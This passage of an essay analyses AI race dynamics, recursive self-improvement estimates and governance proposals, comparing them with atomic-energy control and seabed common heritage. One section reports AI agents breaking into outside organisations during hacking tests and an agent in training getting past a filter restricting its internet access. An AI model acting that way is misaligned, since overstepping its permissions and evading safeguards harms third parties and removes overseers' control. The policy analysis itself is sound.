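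Hardly anyone has measured that second number, so the paper makes a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was not clear that AI made engineers faster at all. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. The survey appears in Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, which describes the model and its tests, and Cunningham and colleagues consider the answer very likely an overestimate. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Even if the engineers are right, the product is only about 0.56.

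The same figures can be used to roughly estimate what happens to a lead. Suppose one company permanently puts 10% more effort into research than its rival, both train with the same computing power, and neither can copy the other. If the loop strength is *g*, the ratio between their algorithms settles at 1.1 raised to the power 1/(1 − *g*).

| Strength of the loop | The leader's eventual advantage in algorithms |
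|---|---|
| 0 (AI does not help with research) | 10% |
| 0.56 (the rough estimate) | about 24% |
| 0.9 | about 160% |
| 1 or more | no limit |

On the present estimate, the loop more than doubles a small advantage and then stops. A moderately stronger loop would have a much larger effect, and the loop seems to be strengthening. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running AI coding tools had grown a hundredfold in six months. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about what to do next in a project with those of its researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude's choice was better in 64% of cases in April 2026, up from 50% for the 2025 models.

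Anthropic has since published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads". Its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development put the share at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February, although people still supervised the work and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The index also measures who does the work, whereas the strength of the loop depends on how much more research gets done. The index could rise without faster progress if, for example, Claude took over a quarter of the tasks but the company then had to wait for chips to run the experiments.

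Chips are a serious constraint. In 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's computing for research and development went on experiments and other work that did not directly train a released model. A company with automated researchers would still need chips to run their experiments, and its rivals might own more of them. Uneven progress can also slow the feedback loop in which AI improves AI. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI makes that process free, the total cost only halves, and further progress depends on how fast people can improve the other. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and they think acceleration is more likely in narrow skills with easily checked answers, such as mathematics and programming, than across the whole economy.

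### The latest claims

Forecasts of full automation have become more confident. In a paper of 28 September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others wrote that, on some tentative extrapolations, AI could carry out months-long research projects by the middle of 2028, according to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study*. Notably, senior people from two competing laboratories signed the paper, but such extrapolations assume that nothing will slow progress.

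In November Alexander Wang, the head of AI at Meta, declared that "superintelligence is arriving", Common Dreams reported. He was reacting to a claim by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Nobody had verified the proof. If it is correct, it will be a remarkable achievement, but only modest evidence about AI's progress in other fields, because mathematics is the sort of subject where Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to advance first. The cosmologist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein replied to such talk that there was no risk of superintelligence coming and that the danger lay in the people who control the software.

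Better evidence may exist but not be public. Globaia reports that on 5 November METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, with most of the key evidence blacked out because it could help rivals go faster. Governments and citizens would need this evidence to judge whether one company is about to pull far ahead of the others.

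### Why past lead changes cannot settle the matter

Almost all the lead changes since 2024 happened while people did most of the research, so they show what happens when the loop is weak. Similarly, as engineers add fuel to a nuclear reactor, every chain reaction dies out until the pile reaches a critical size, and then the next one keeps going. The engineers could not have worked out how close they were to that size by counting the reactions that had died out.

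The pace of progress is a somewhat better guide than the number of lead changes. According to Epoch AI, the leading score on its index has risen in a straight line since September 2024. Cunningham and colleagues treat the index as a logarithmic scale, so a straight line means a constant rate of growth, and a self-sustaining acceleration would bend it upwards. Extending the line from o1-mini or o1 gives a score of roughly 167 to 170 for November 2026, but Globaia puts the actual score at 174. The difference could be the beginning of a bend, an ordinary fluctuation or the result of a change in how Epoch calculates the scores.

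A lead can also become far more important while staying the same length in months. At 14 points a year, a company that is two months ahead leads by just over 2 points. If both companies progress ten times as fast once their AI reaches a certain level, the leader will still be two months ahead, but by about 23 points. That is roughly the gap between o1-mini and GPT-5.5 Pro, which the industry took nineteen months to cover. If progress became that fast, the short leads of recent years would be long enough for the strong form to come true.

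The index also doesn't cover models that a company keeps to itself. Until now developers have had to release their best models to earn money from them, and rivals have been able to study those models. A company that believed its AI was about to improve itself might use it only for research, and outsiders would see nothing unusual on the index.

Even then, a large technical lead would not automatically give its owner power over everybody else. According to Epoch AI's summary, its researchers JS Denain and Anson Ho argue that predictions about AI-driven technology often assume a very capable AI and neglect how hard the technology would be to build. Factories, for instance, take time to construct, and rivals with armies might act before they are finished. Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless list power imbalances among the likely effects of an acceleration, and think that even a small difference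 in technical skill could become a large difference in power. The strong claim, that a lead would give its owner power over everybody else, is unproven and describes something that has not happened, but it would be reckless to treat it as refuted.

### What belief in the race has done

Whether or not the strong form is true, companies have acted on the fear of falling behind. The clearest example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company needs before it develops more capable AI. In earlier versions, Anthropic pledged to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this unconditional pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

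The new rule closely resembles the 2013 race model, in which the leader is only as careful as its lead allows. The case for the rule is that if Anthropic stopped and a less careful company carried on, the world might end up with the same dangerous AI and one fewer careful developer. A pledge that a company would break under pressure is also arguably of little use.

But the condition makes a pause unlikely. Since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, no AI model has led Epoch's index for much more than three months, and the typical lead has been far shorter and often within the margin of error. If a "significant" lead is longer than that, Anthropic would rarely if ever have met the condition. And if every developer adopted the same rule, they would all keep developing during a close race, which is when the model predicts the least safety.

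OpenAI and Anthropic both voluntarily paused some work within six months of Transformer covering the new policy under the headline *The end of voluntary pauses*. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI then stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations in its own tests, halted external hacking evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

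OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got past a filter meant to restrict its internet access. The company said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, along with any testing or use that let them operate tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions, according to Reuters.

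These decisions are evidence that competition doesn't make restraint impossible. The August pause did OpenAI no obvious commercial harm, since it began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and the model set a new record on Epoch's index. Investors still valued the company at $1.25 trillion in November, after the second pause. However, both companies stopped only after their systems had attacked someone or escaped a restriction, and each decided for itself what to stop and when to resume. The August pause also lasted only two weeks, compared with a typical lead of seven weeks, so it is weak evidence of what either company would do if safety required it to wait a year.

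## Public monopoly over atomic energy, and AI projects modelled on it

A stricter approach than voluntary pauses would take the most dangerous work away from all competitors and give it to one public body. Governments tried this twice with atomic energy in 1946. The United Nations debated a world authority over uranium but never created one. The United States made its own atomic industry a state monopoly, which stayed largely intact for eight years. Several plans for AI copy this design.

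### An authority that would own the mines

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State asked a committee under Dean Acheson to work out a policy on atomic weapons. The committee appointed five consultants: the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, three senior managers from private industry, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public electricity company. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, concluded that an international body should own the dangerous parts of the atomic energy industry.

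The consultants had started with a more modest plan, in which each country would run its own atomic industry and inspectors would check that nobody was building bombs, but they rejected it unanimously. Atomic power and bombs share many production steps, so an inspector would have to guess what the owner intended to do later. They cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, which separates out the explosive form of uranium, would need 300 inspectors. Few good scientists would want the job, and an agency that only policed others would soon fail to recognise new methods. Countries that suspected their rivals of cheating would also have a reason to cheat.

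*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed replacing rival owners with an Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium and do all the mining. The Authority would also run the refineries, the separation plants and the reactors that made explosive material, and do its own research on explosives. Outside these dangerous steps, countries and companies could still do most other research and run safer reactors under licence. The Authority would lease them fuel in a "denatured" form, meant to be hard to turn into a bomb. The report left open how to compensate the owners of the mines.

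Ownership would make inspection much easier. If only the Authority may mine uranium, any other mine is a "red light" in itself, and nobody has to find out what the uranium is for. The consultants thought it far easier to spot a banned activity than the misuse of a lawful one.

The consultants also worried about the plan breaking down. The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among countries, so that none could gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its soil. It would take over the mines first, then the production plants, and research on explosives last. The United States would not have to stop making bombs at the outset. The plan would hasten the end of the American monopoly, but the consultants expected it to end anyway. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save a well-equipped country up to one year of a five-year bomb programme.

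### Why the United Nations could not agree

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, Baruch accepted most of it but made one major change. He insisted on punishments, which the consultants had left out because they did not want to suggest that they mistrusted the Soviet Union.

*The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch's speech of 14 June 1946, proposed penalties for any country that illegally held a bomb or the material for one, seized one of the Authority's plants, or ran a dangerous project without a licence. Under the UN Charter, any of the five great powers could veto a punishment, and Baruch wanted no veto in these cases. He argued that another country would need perhaps several years to build a bomb from nothing, but might do it in 12 months or less if it seized an Authority plant.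 The United States would give up its own bombs only once the system of control was working.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with the steps in the opposite order. He proposed a treaty under which countries would ban atomic weapons, destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*. Control of the industry would come afterwards, and the veto would stay. According to the record of the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947), Gromyko later pointed out that countries had already agreed to ban poison gas and germ warfare, and saw no reason for a ban on atomic weapons to wait for a full system of inspection. Baruch thought nobody would trust a ban without such a system.

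Whether control or the ban came first, one side would be exposed. If control came first, the Soviet Union would have to open its territory to foreign geologists and hand over its uranium while the Americans still had bombs. If the ban came first, the Americans would destroy their bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

Gromyko also objected to international ownership itself. In March 1947 he argued that the Soviet Union could not rely on the goodwill of the control body's majority and would not let the body decide the fate of the Soviet economy (Wanganui Chronicle, *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*, 1947). That objection applied to the consultants' original plan as much as to Baruch's version.

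At the end of December 1946, the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and it never took effect.

The Baruch Plan would probably have failed even without Baruch's attack on the veto. Some delegates were already calling that attack "unrealistic" in private, according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's files, notes that Stalin launched a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb. In November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, but within the Security Council system, where he would have kept his veto. Forty years later, Gromyko wrote that he was certain Stalin would not have given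 up his own bomb. The Americans did not consider concessions on the main plan either. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

### The American monopoly and the return of private owners

Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, while the UN was still debating. The Act created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and gave it ownership of all fissionable material in the country and the plants that produced it in quantity. Private prospectors could still mine uranium, but they needed a licence to pass the ore on, and the Commission was in practice their only customer. Nobody could patent an invention that was useful only for weapons or for producing fissionable material. Information about these subjects and about atomic power was secret from the moment it existed until the Commission released it, even if a private scientist had discovered it.

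Companies still did much of the work. General Electric ran the reactors at Hanford, for example, and Union Carbide ran plants at Oak Ridge. As contractors, they had the engineers and the practical knowledge but did not own the plants or what the plants produced.

By 1954 the case for this arrangement had weakened. Secrecy had not prevented a Soviet bomb, and Britain and the Soviet Union were developing atomic power. American electricity companies could not own reactors or their fuel, or see much of the research they needed to design a reactor. President Eisenhower also wanted to offer peaceful atomic technology to friendly countries, which the 1946 law largely prevented. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies own reactors under licence, patent civilian inventions and apply for access to secret data. The government still owned the fuel and leased it to the companies.

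Private companies wanted to own reactors without bearing the full cost of an accident. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which required up to $60 million of private insurance for each large reactor, promised a further $500 million of public money, and capped liability at the sum of the two. The public therefore still bore much of the risk after reactors passed into private ownership.

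In 1964 Congress allowed private ownership of the fuel too. Prospectors had found far more uranium than anyone expected in 1946, the military had a large stockpile, and leasing tied up public money in fuel that companies could buy for themselves. Lawmakers also accepted that the government could control who held the material, and how they guarded it, through licences instead of ownership. The United States gave up much of its ownership but kept control over who could build a reactor.

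Another weakness of the Commission was that it was responsible for both promoting and regulating atomic energy. During the 1960s, a growing number of critics complained that its safety rules were too lax. Congress abolished it and from 1975 gave the two jobs to separate agencies. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* had recommended combining them, so that the people looking for violations would understand the latest technology. A public AI laboratory would face the same dilemma, because its inspectors may not know what to look for unless they also build advanced systems, and may then be reluctant to stop their own project.

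### One laboratory for the most dangerous AI

The AI proposal closest to the 1946 plan is *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023). MAGIC would be a single secure facility, and the only institution in the world legally allowed to train AI models using more than a set amount of computing power. Companies could still build smaller and more specialised systems, and researchers elsewhere could still work on basic problems of AI safety.

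*Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) describes the same laboratory in more detail. It would have an isolated computer network, security clearances for staff and strict rules on access. Miotti and Wasil expect the global cap on computing power to let the laboratory's researchers work on controlling powerful AI without racing anyone. New systems would follow only after world leaders and experts had judged them safe and beneficial.

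The member states would jointly support MAGIC and share the benefits, so control, income and permission to build would all become international. To enforce the cap, they would have to monitor and control the hardware used to train AI. The 2023 paper does not address whether countries would agree to a moratorium or which laws would enforce it, the problems that defeated the 1946 plan.

The consultants wanted to spread dangerous atomic plants around the world, but MAGIC puts the best researchers and the most powerful models in one place, where the host country could seize them if the agreement collapsed. Baruch thought that a country that seized a plant would still need months to make a bomb. A country that seized a model, by contrast, could use it at once if it had enough chips to run it. Several sites under joint guard would reduce the host's advantage, but each extra site would be another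 place where someone could steal the weights.

A less drastic treaty would resemble the American law after 1964, under which private owners need a licence. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals including MAGIC, and recommends strict oversight above a threshold of computing power. Outside auditors would examine the models, their security and how the company is run, and an international network of AI safety institutes could halt development if the risks were unacceptable. Companies would keep their models and profits, but would no longer have the final say over whether to continue development.

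### Plans for a "CERN for AI"

Twelve countries founded CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954. Its members pay according to national income, and each has one vote in its council. Its founding convention forbids military work and requires it to make its results available to everyone.

People who propose a "CERN for AI" usually want a large public laboratory with shared computers, and few of them would ban private competitors. The name fits MAGIC poorly because MAGIC, unlike CERN, would have to keep its most important results secret. A laboratory that published everything would make its models available to everyone, including people who wanted to misuse them.

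The best-known plan is a €100 billion European proposal. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, signalled support for it in July 2024, according to a Euractiv report that *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* cites. The Commission's later steps were smaller and more commercial. In February 2025 it announced a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres that governments and private investors would finance together, and compared the partnership to CERN. In November 2025 it launched RAISE, a pilot scheme with a budget of about €107 million that gives scientists computing power, data and funding for AI. Neither scheme creates a single European laboratory to train frontier models or restricts what private companies may do.

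Cost is a large part of the difficulty. Even the full €100 billion would be roughly half of what Anthropic alone has promised to spend with Google and Amazon. CERN spends less than €2 billion a year.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes something in between, a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies that would carry out the largest training runs. An international agency would certify each country's AI regulation, and countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips.

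| Plan | Private frontier work | Who governs and pays | How to check compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Illegal | Member states together | Monitoring of chips and training runs worldwide |
| European "CERN for AI" schemes | Legal | European Union, governments and private investors | No ban to enforce |
| US-led allied partnership | Companies take part as partners | The United States, its allies and companies | Certified national regulation, with access to chips as the reward |
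| Treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety* | Legal under supervision | Companies build, safety institutes supervise | Audits above a computing threshold |

None of the proposed international laboratories existed by October 2026. Researchers were still discussing the idea that month, when *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cited *Taking control* alongside work on a CERN for AI.

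### Can chips play the part of uranium?

Barnard and colleagues were hopeful about control because nobody could make a bomb without uranium. They admitted that control would be vastly harder if clay or iron would do. Uranium is heavy and radioactive, and a plant can weigh what comes in and what goes out, so a loss of ten kilograms would show up in its accounts.

The weights of an AI model have none of these properties. A thief can copy them onto a portable hard drive, and an inventory would show nothing missing. An authority could not recover every copy of a leaked model or recall the open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

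Chips are much more like uranium. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that they are a good point of control because outsiders can detect and count them, suppliers can refuse to sell them, and very few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The largest data centres also use as much electricity as a city, which makes them hard to hide.

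But a data centre is not a "red light", because the same chips can train a forbidden model, answer customers' questions or forecast the weather. Inspectors would have to find out what lawful data centres were being used for, a task the consultants of 1946 considered hopeless. MAGIC could avoid this by owning every large data centre in the world, as the Atomic Development Authority would have owned every uranium mine, but it would then be running much of the world's cloud computing.

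Supporters of monitoring reply that technology can do some of the inspectors' work. Governments could keep a register of advanced chips, and the chips could report their location or keep a record of large training runs, which inspectors could check without reading a company's private data. This might work well against a company that needs its government's goodwill, but it is less convincing against a government that has the chips in its own buildings and can spend years looking for a way to tamper with them. Smugglers have already moved advanced chips past American export controls, so a register would start with gaps.

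If algorithms keep improving threefold each year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, developers could match one of today's models with a ninth of the computing power in two years and a twenty-seventh in three. A cap on computing power would have to fall just as fast to keep the same capability out of reach, and it would cover more and more ordinary data centres. Developers might also divide one training run among many small sites, although this is slower and less convenient.

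In 1946 the uranium separation plants at Oak Ridge were enormous and used huge amounts of power. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* said this would probably always be true, but was "not a law of nature". Engineers later developed gas centrifuges, which need only a few per cent of the electricity and fit into much smaller buildings. Uranium became harder to control, but controlling it still slowed the spread of the bomb. Controlling chips could likewise slow the spread of advanced AI for some years, though not for ever, and the delay would be valuable if researchers used it to make AI safer.

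### How much of the race would remain

A European laboratory that trained its own frontier models would be one more competitor. It might be careful, but it would not give OpenAI or Google any reason to slow down. The allied partnership would merge some competitors and leave others outside. MAGIC would end the race if every state capable of building advanced AI joined and kept its promise.

The 2013 race model can be used to make a rough estimate of the risk if one capable rival stays out of a merger. With five teams, enmity of 0.5, μ = 2 and public capabilities, the risk of disaster is 45%. If four of the teams merge into a project as capable as its best member, the risk falls to about 22%. However, a race between two blocs might be more bitter than one between companies. If enmity rises to 1, the risk is about 38%, which removes most of the benefit of the merger.

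A country that stayed outside would also limit how long the others could pause. Chinese models have been about seven months behind American ones on average. If the United States and its allies stopped for a year and China carried on at the same pace, Chinese developers would be ahead before the year ended. They might progress more slowly without American models to learn from, but a government deciding whether to stop could not count on that.

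So a consortium needs a way to bring in or restrain states that would prefer to stay out. Refusing to sell them chips is milder than the punishments Baruch had in mind, and suppliers could do it without a Security Council vote. This works best against countries that import all their chips. China's participation matters most, but it is building its own chip industry, partly because of American export controls, and each advance makes the threat less effective.

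## The deep seabed as common heritage, and proposals to give AI the same status

The atomic plans of 1946 dealt with mines and factories that already had owners. Two decades later, the United Nations took up the deep seabed beyond any country's waters, which nobody had claimed. About 170 countries have since joined a treaty that bars any state or company from owning it. This is the clearest case of governments agreeing that no one may own a valuable resource, and some people want to give AI a similar status.

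### Pardo's proposal

On 1 November 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, spoke for more than three hours about the seabed and its minerals. Large areas of the ocean floor hold manganese nodules, lumps of ore about the size of potatoes that also contain nickel, copper and cobalt. Pardo cited estimates by the writer John Mero that the Pacific's nodules held enough copper for 6,000 years at the 1960 rate of use, while known reserves on land would last 40 years. Mero thought a ton of nodules would cost about $28.50 to mine, ship and process, and would yield metals worth $40 to $100.

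Pardo feared a race for the seabed. Existing law encouraged countries with the right technology to take it for themselves, and he predicted a "competitive scramble" greater than the colonial division of Asia and Africa. According to the United Nations' *First Committee, 1515th Meeting* (1967), he thought some countries might even seek "near-unbreakable world dominance" through control of the ocean floor. People now have a similar fear that one AI developer could gain a decisive strategic advantage. Pardo also quoted an American congressman who saw no reason to rush and warned that new legal barriers would deter investment before anyone had developed the means to mine.

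Under Roman law, the first person to take something unowned could keep it, but some things were open to everyone and nobody could take them. Buttigieg (2016) explains in *Arvid Pardo* that Pardo wanted something different from both, because open access mostly helps those with the technology to use it. Under common heritage, an international agency would manage the seabed as a trustee for everyone, including future generations, and would give special regard to poor countries.

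In 1969 the General Assembly called on states and companies to stay out of the deep seabed until countries had agreed on an international regime. Pardo had first proposed this moratorium two years earlier, according to Elisabeth Mann Borgese's introduction to his *The Common Heritage* (1975). The resolution passed by 62 votes to 28, with 28 abstentions, but the United States and the Soviet Union both voted against it. In December 1970 the Assembly declared the seabed and its resources the common heritage of mankind, by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions. Countries probably found the declaration easier to support because they could argue later about what it meant. Some delegations had already objected that "common heritage" lacked legal content, according to a United Nations record of the 1969 debate.

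### Who owns the seabed under the Convention

The principle became treaty law in Part XI of the Law of the Sea Convention, which countries began signing in December 1982. Its central articles appear in the United Nations' *Section 2. Principles Governing the Area*, where "the Area" means the seabed beyond national jurisdiction:

- *Article 136* makes the Area and its resources the common heritage of mankind.
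- *Article 137* forbids any state, company or person to take any part of the Area. All rights in its resources belong to "mankind as a whole", and the International Seabed Authority acts on humanity's behalf. Nobody may sell the resources while they lie on the seabed, but a miner that follows the Authority's rules may sell the minerals it recovers.
- *Article 138* requires states to follow these rules and the UN Charter in their conduct towards the Area.
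- *Article 139* makes states responsible for ensuring that their companies comply. A state that sponsors a careless miner escapes liability if it took all necessary steps to control it.
- *Article 140* requires mining to benefit humanity as a whole, with particular regard to developing countries, and tells the Authority to share the financial gains fairly.

Private companies can therefore still mine and make a profit. The Authority controls who may mine and on what terms, and it collects part of the income.

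The Convention also gave poorer countries a way to mine the seabed themselves. A company that wanted a licence had to offer the Authority two sites of equal estimated value. The company would get one, and the Authority would keep the other for developing countries or for the Enterprise, the Authority's own mining business.

A reserved site is of little use without the equipment to mine it. Article 144 requires states to cooperate in passing on technology, and an annex to the Convention went much further by requiring licensed companies to sell their mining technology to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms if it could not buy anything as good on the open market. Developing countries that planned to mine a reserved site could make the same demand.

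### Why the United States refused

The conference adopted the Convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it, and President Reagan announced that he would not sign. He accepted most of the Convention, but objected to the compulsory sale of technology, the limits on production and the lack of a guaranteed American say in the Authority. He also objected that other countries could later change the mining rules without the US Senate's consent. Britain and West Germany did not sign either. The developed countries argued, in Buttigieg's summary, that the regime would discourage mining by individual states and private companies.

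These countries had much of the technology and money needed for seabed mining, so the Authority could achieve little without them. In 1994 the General Assembly adopted an agreement that overrides Part XI wherever the two conflict.

| Issue | Convention of 1982 | Agreement of 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Companies must sell it to the Enterprise if it has no other good source | The Enterprise and developing countries buy it on the open market or obtain it through joint ventures |
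| The Enterprise | Member states must help pay for its first mine | It starts with joint ventures, and states need not pay for a mine |
| Production | Limits protect countries that mine the same metals on land | No such limits |
| Decisions | No guaranteed seat for the United States on the Authority's council | A seat for the largest economy, and groups such as the main consumers can block decisions |
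| Changes to the rules | Three quarters of the members could eventually bind the rest | Members drop this procedure |

Germany, France, Japan and Britain had all joined by 1997. The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate has never voted on whether to join the Convention. The developing countries had given up the compulsory sale of technology and much of their voting power without bringing in the United States, whose objections had shaped the new terms.

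Buttigieg calls the outcome a "travesty" of Pardo's idea. That seems too harsh, since the ban on ownership and the duty to share benefits both survived. But Pardo was unhappy even with the 1982 version. He said coastal states had reduced the common heritage to "a few fish and a little seaweed" by extending their rights up to 200 miles from shore and taking the most valuable fish and minerals.

### Mining under American law

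The United States had passed its own Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act in 1980. The Act lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license American companies to mine in international waters. Under it, the United States claims no sovereignty over the seabed but treats mining as a freedom of the high seas, like fishing or navigation. The United States therefore accepts the Convention's rule that no country may annex the seabed, but not its requirement that miners get the Authority's permission.

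This disagreement had little practical effect until 2025. The Metals Company, a Canadian business, had spent years exploring the Pacific under contracts with the Authority, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga. The Authority still hadn't finished its rules for commercial mining, and in early 2025 the company turned to the American system, according to Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026). In April 2025 President Trump ordered NOAA to speed up its reviews, and the company's American subsidiary applied within days. Leticia Carvalho, the Authority's secretary-general, replied that no state had the right to mine the Area outside the Convention.

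In January 2026 NOAA began letting companies apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit together, according to PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026). The Metals Company then enlarged its mining application from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres, the size of Lithuania, as Canadian Mining Journal reported in *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor*. In May NOAA certified a separate application from the company to explore 122,000 square kilometres. Certification allows NOAA to begin an environmental review, after which it decides on the licence. It is not itself a licence, despite the headline in Investing News Network.

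Conservation groups sued over this certification on 30 September, claiming that NOAA had withheld documents the public was entitled to see, according to the Center for Biological Diversity, one of the plaintiffs, in *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). In November The Metals Company said it expected NOAA to decide by mid-December whether to certify the mining application, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). The company hopes to have its permit by the end of March 2027. A NOAA official speaking at a conference in Japan was less ambitious, promising a first mining permit within 12 months, according to van Dyke, in *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*.

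The Trump administration also awarded its first deep-sea exploration leases in November (Tomassoni, 2026, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*). Those leases cover American waters, so they do not conflict with the common heritage principle.

Whether mining without the Authority would be illegal depends on whether the Convention's rules now bind countries that never joined. A treaty normally binds only its members, but a rule can become customary international law if states generally follow it and regard it as binding. Perkins Coie's *Critical Minerals At A Critical Point* (2026) notes that the United States treats the Convention as reflecting customary law, which makes its exception for the mining rules look convenient. But the United States has objected to those rules since before they took effect. Buttigieg supports Pardo's idea but concludes that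 common heritage never became customary law.

The Authority has no ships or police to stop an American licence holder. Its members have some leverage, because article 137 forbids them to recognise rights to minerals obtained outside the system. The Metals Company may need overseas plants to process its nodules, and governments that belong to the Convention could bar those plants from accepting them. But a declaration of common heritage binds only those who accept it, and a capable outsider can go first. The Metals Company itself started inside the system. It collected much of its environmental data under the Authority's contracts and now uses that research to support its American application. If it earns money this way, other companies will have less reason to wait for the Authority.

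### Calls to treat AI as a shared heritage

The idea that knowledge might also be common heritage is as old as Pardo's proposal. Peter Serracino Inglott, a Maltese philosopher whom the prime minister consulted about a peace initiative, later recalled thinking that the common heritage should include the seabed and, "even more clearly", knowledge. Some writers now apply this idea to AGI, arguing that it belongs to everyone because developers train it on centuries of human work. They call for public ownership, but usually don't say which body would hold title to the models or how it would acquire them from their present owners.

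Others would let companies keep ownership of their models. Jalal Awan, writing in 2023 as a participant in a summer programme at the research institute IIASA, called AI a common good to which users around the world contribute data. He proposed separating civilian from military AI and combining existing international principles with American guidance on managing risk. Countries might cooperate more under these rules.

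The most far-reaching proposal is the Global AI Assembly, or GAIA, in One Project's *How to Make AI Serve the Public*. One Project, which campaigns for economic democracy, wants the public to hold a governing share in every AI company above a certain size and to receive part of the wealth AI creates. Citizens chosen by lottery would hear from experts and then set goals and limits for AI, and a technical body would turn their decisions into standards. One Project thinks the public is most likely to obtain the shares in a crisis, when companies need public money and governments demand equity in return.

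GAIA would therefore change control rights and income rights. One Project supports its demand for shares with the history of American radio. Congress declared the airwaves public in the 1920s and gave broadcasters duties to the public, but industry lobbying gradually removed every meaningful one. On this account, legal public ownership achieves little if private companies keep control of the resource.

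One Project's comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is less convincing. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites but owns no share in the companies that run them. GAIA would need national governments, especially the US government, to give an international body power over some of their countries' most valuable companies. One Project also argues that GAIA could work without China, as long as the democracies that control the supply of advanced chips cooperate. It notes that the IAEA did not need the Soviet Union to agree on every point. But the Soviet Union was a founding member of the IAEA, while a GAIA without China would leave out the United States' main rival.

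### The UN and China

The Global Digital Compact, which UN member states adopted in September 2024, commits them to govern AI "for the benefit of humanity". It also lists open AI models among "digital public goods", alongside open-source software and open data, and encourages countries to develop and share them. The Compact is not legally binding, and companies remain free to keep their models closed.

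In August 2025 the General Assembly followed up by creating a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which every member state has a seat. Neither has binding power, as One Project notes, but the United States still objects to the direction of this work. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the UN that his country rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI.

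China uses similar language to the UN. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan, published in July 2025, says AI can be an international public good that benefits humanity. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at the same time, with Shanghai as its likely home. China wants the organisation to coordinate rules and help poorer countries use and develop AI. This would widen access but not change who owns a model. Alibaba, for example, would still own Qwen and could keep its next version private.

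Self-interest may explain part of this disagreement. Chinese developers have usually been months behind American ones, so China would gain from any duty to share technology, while the United States would mostly be giving it away. Industrial and developing countries split over seabed technology in much the same way.

### Can the seabed rules work for AI?

Article 137, applied literally to AI, would forbid anyone from owning a frontier model. Companies could run the models under licence and sell the answers, as miners may sell the ore they recover. An international authority would grant the licences and collect part of the revenue.

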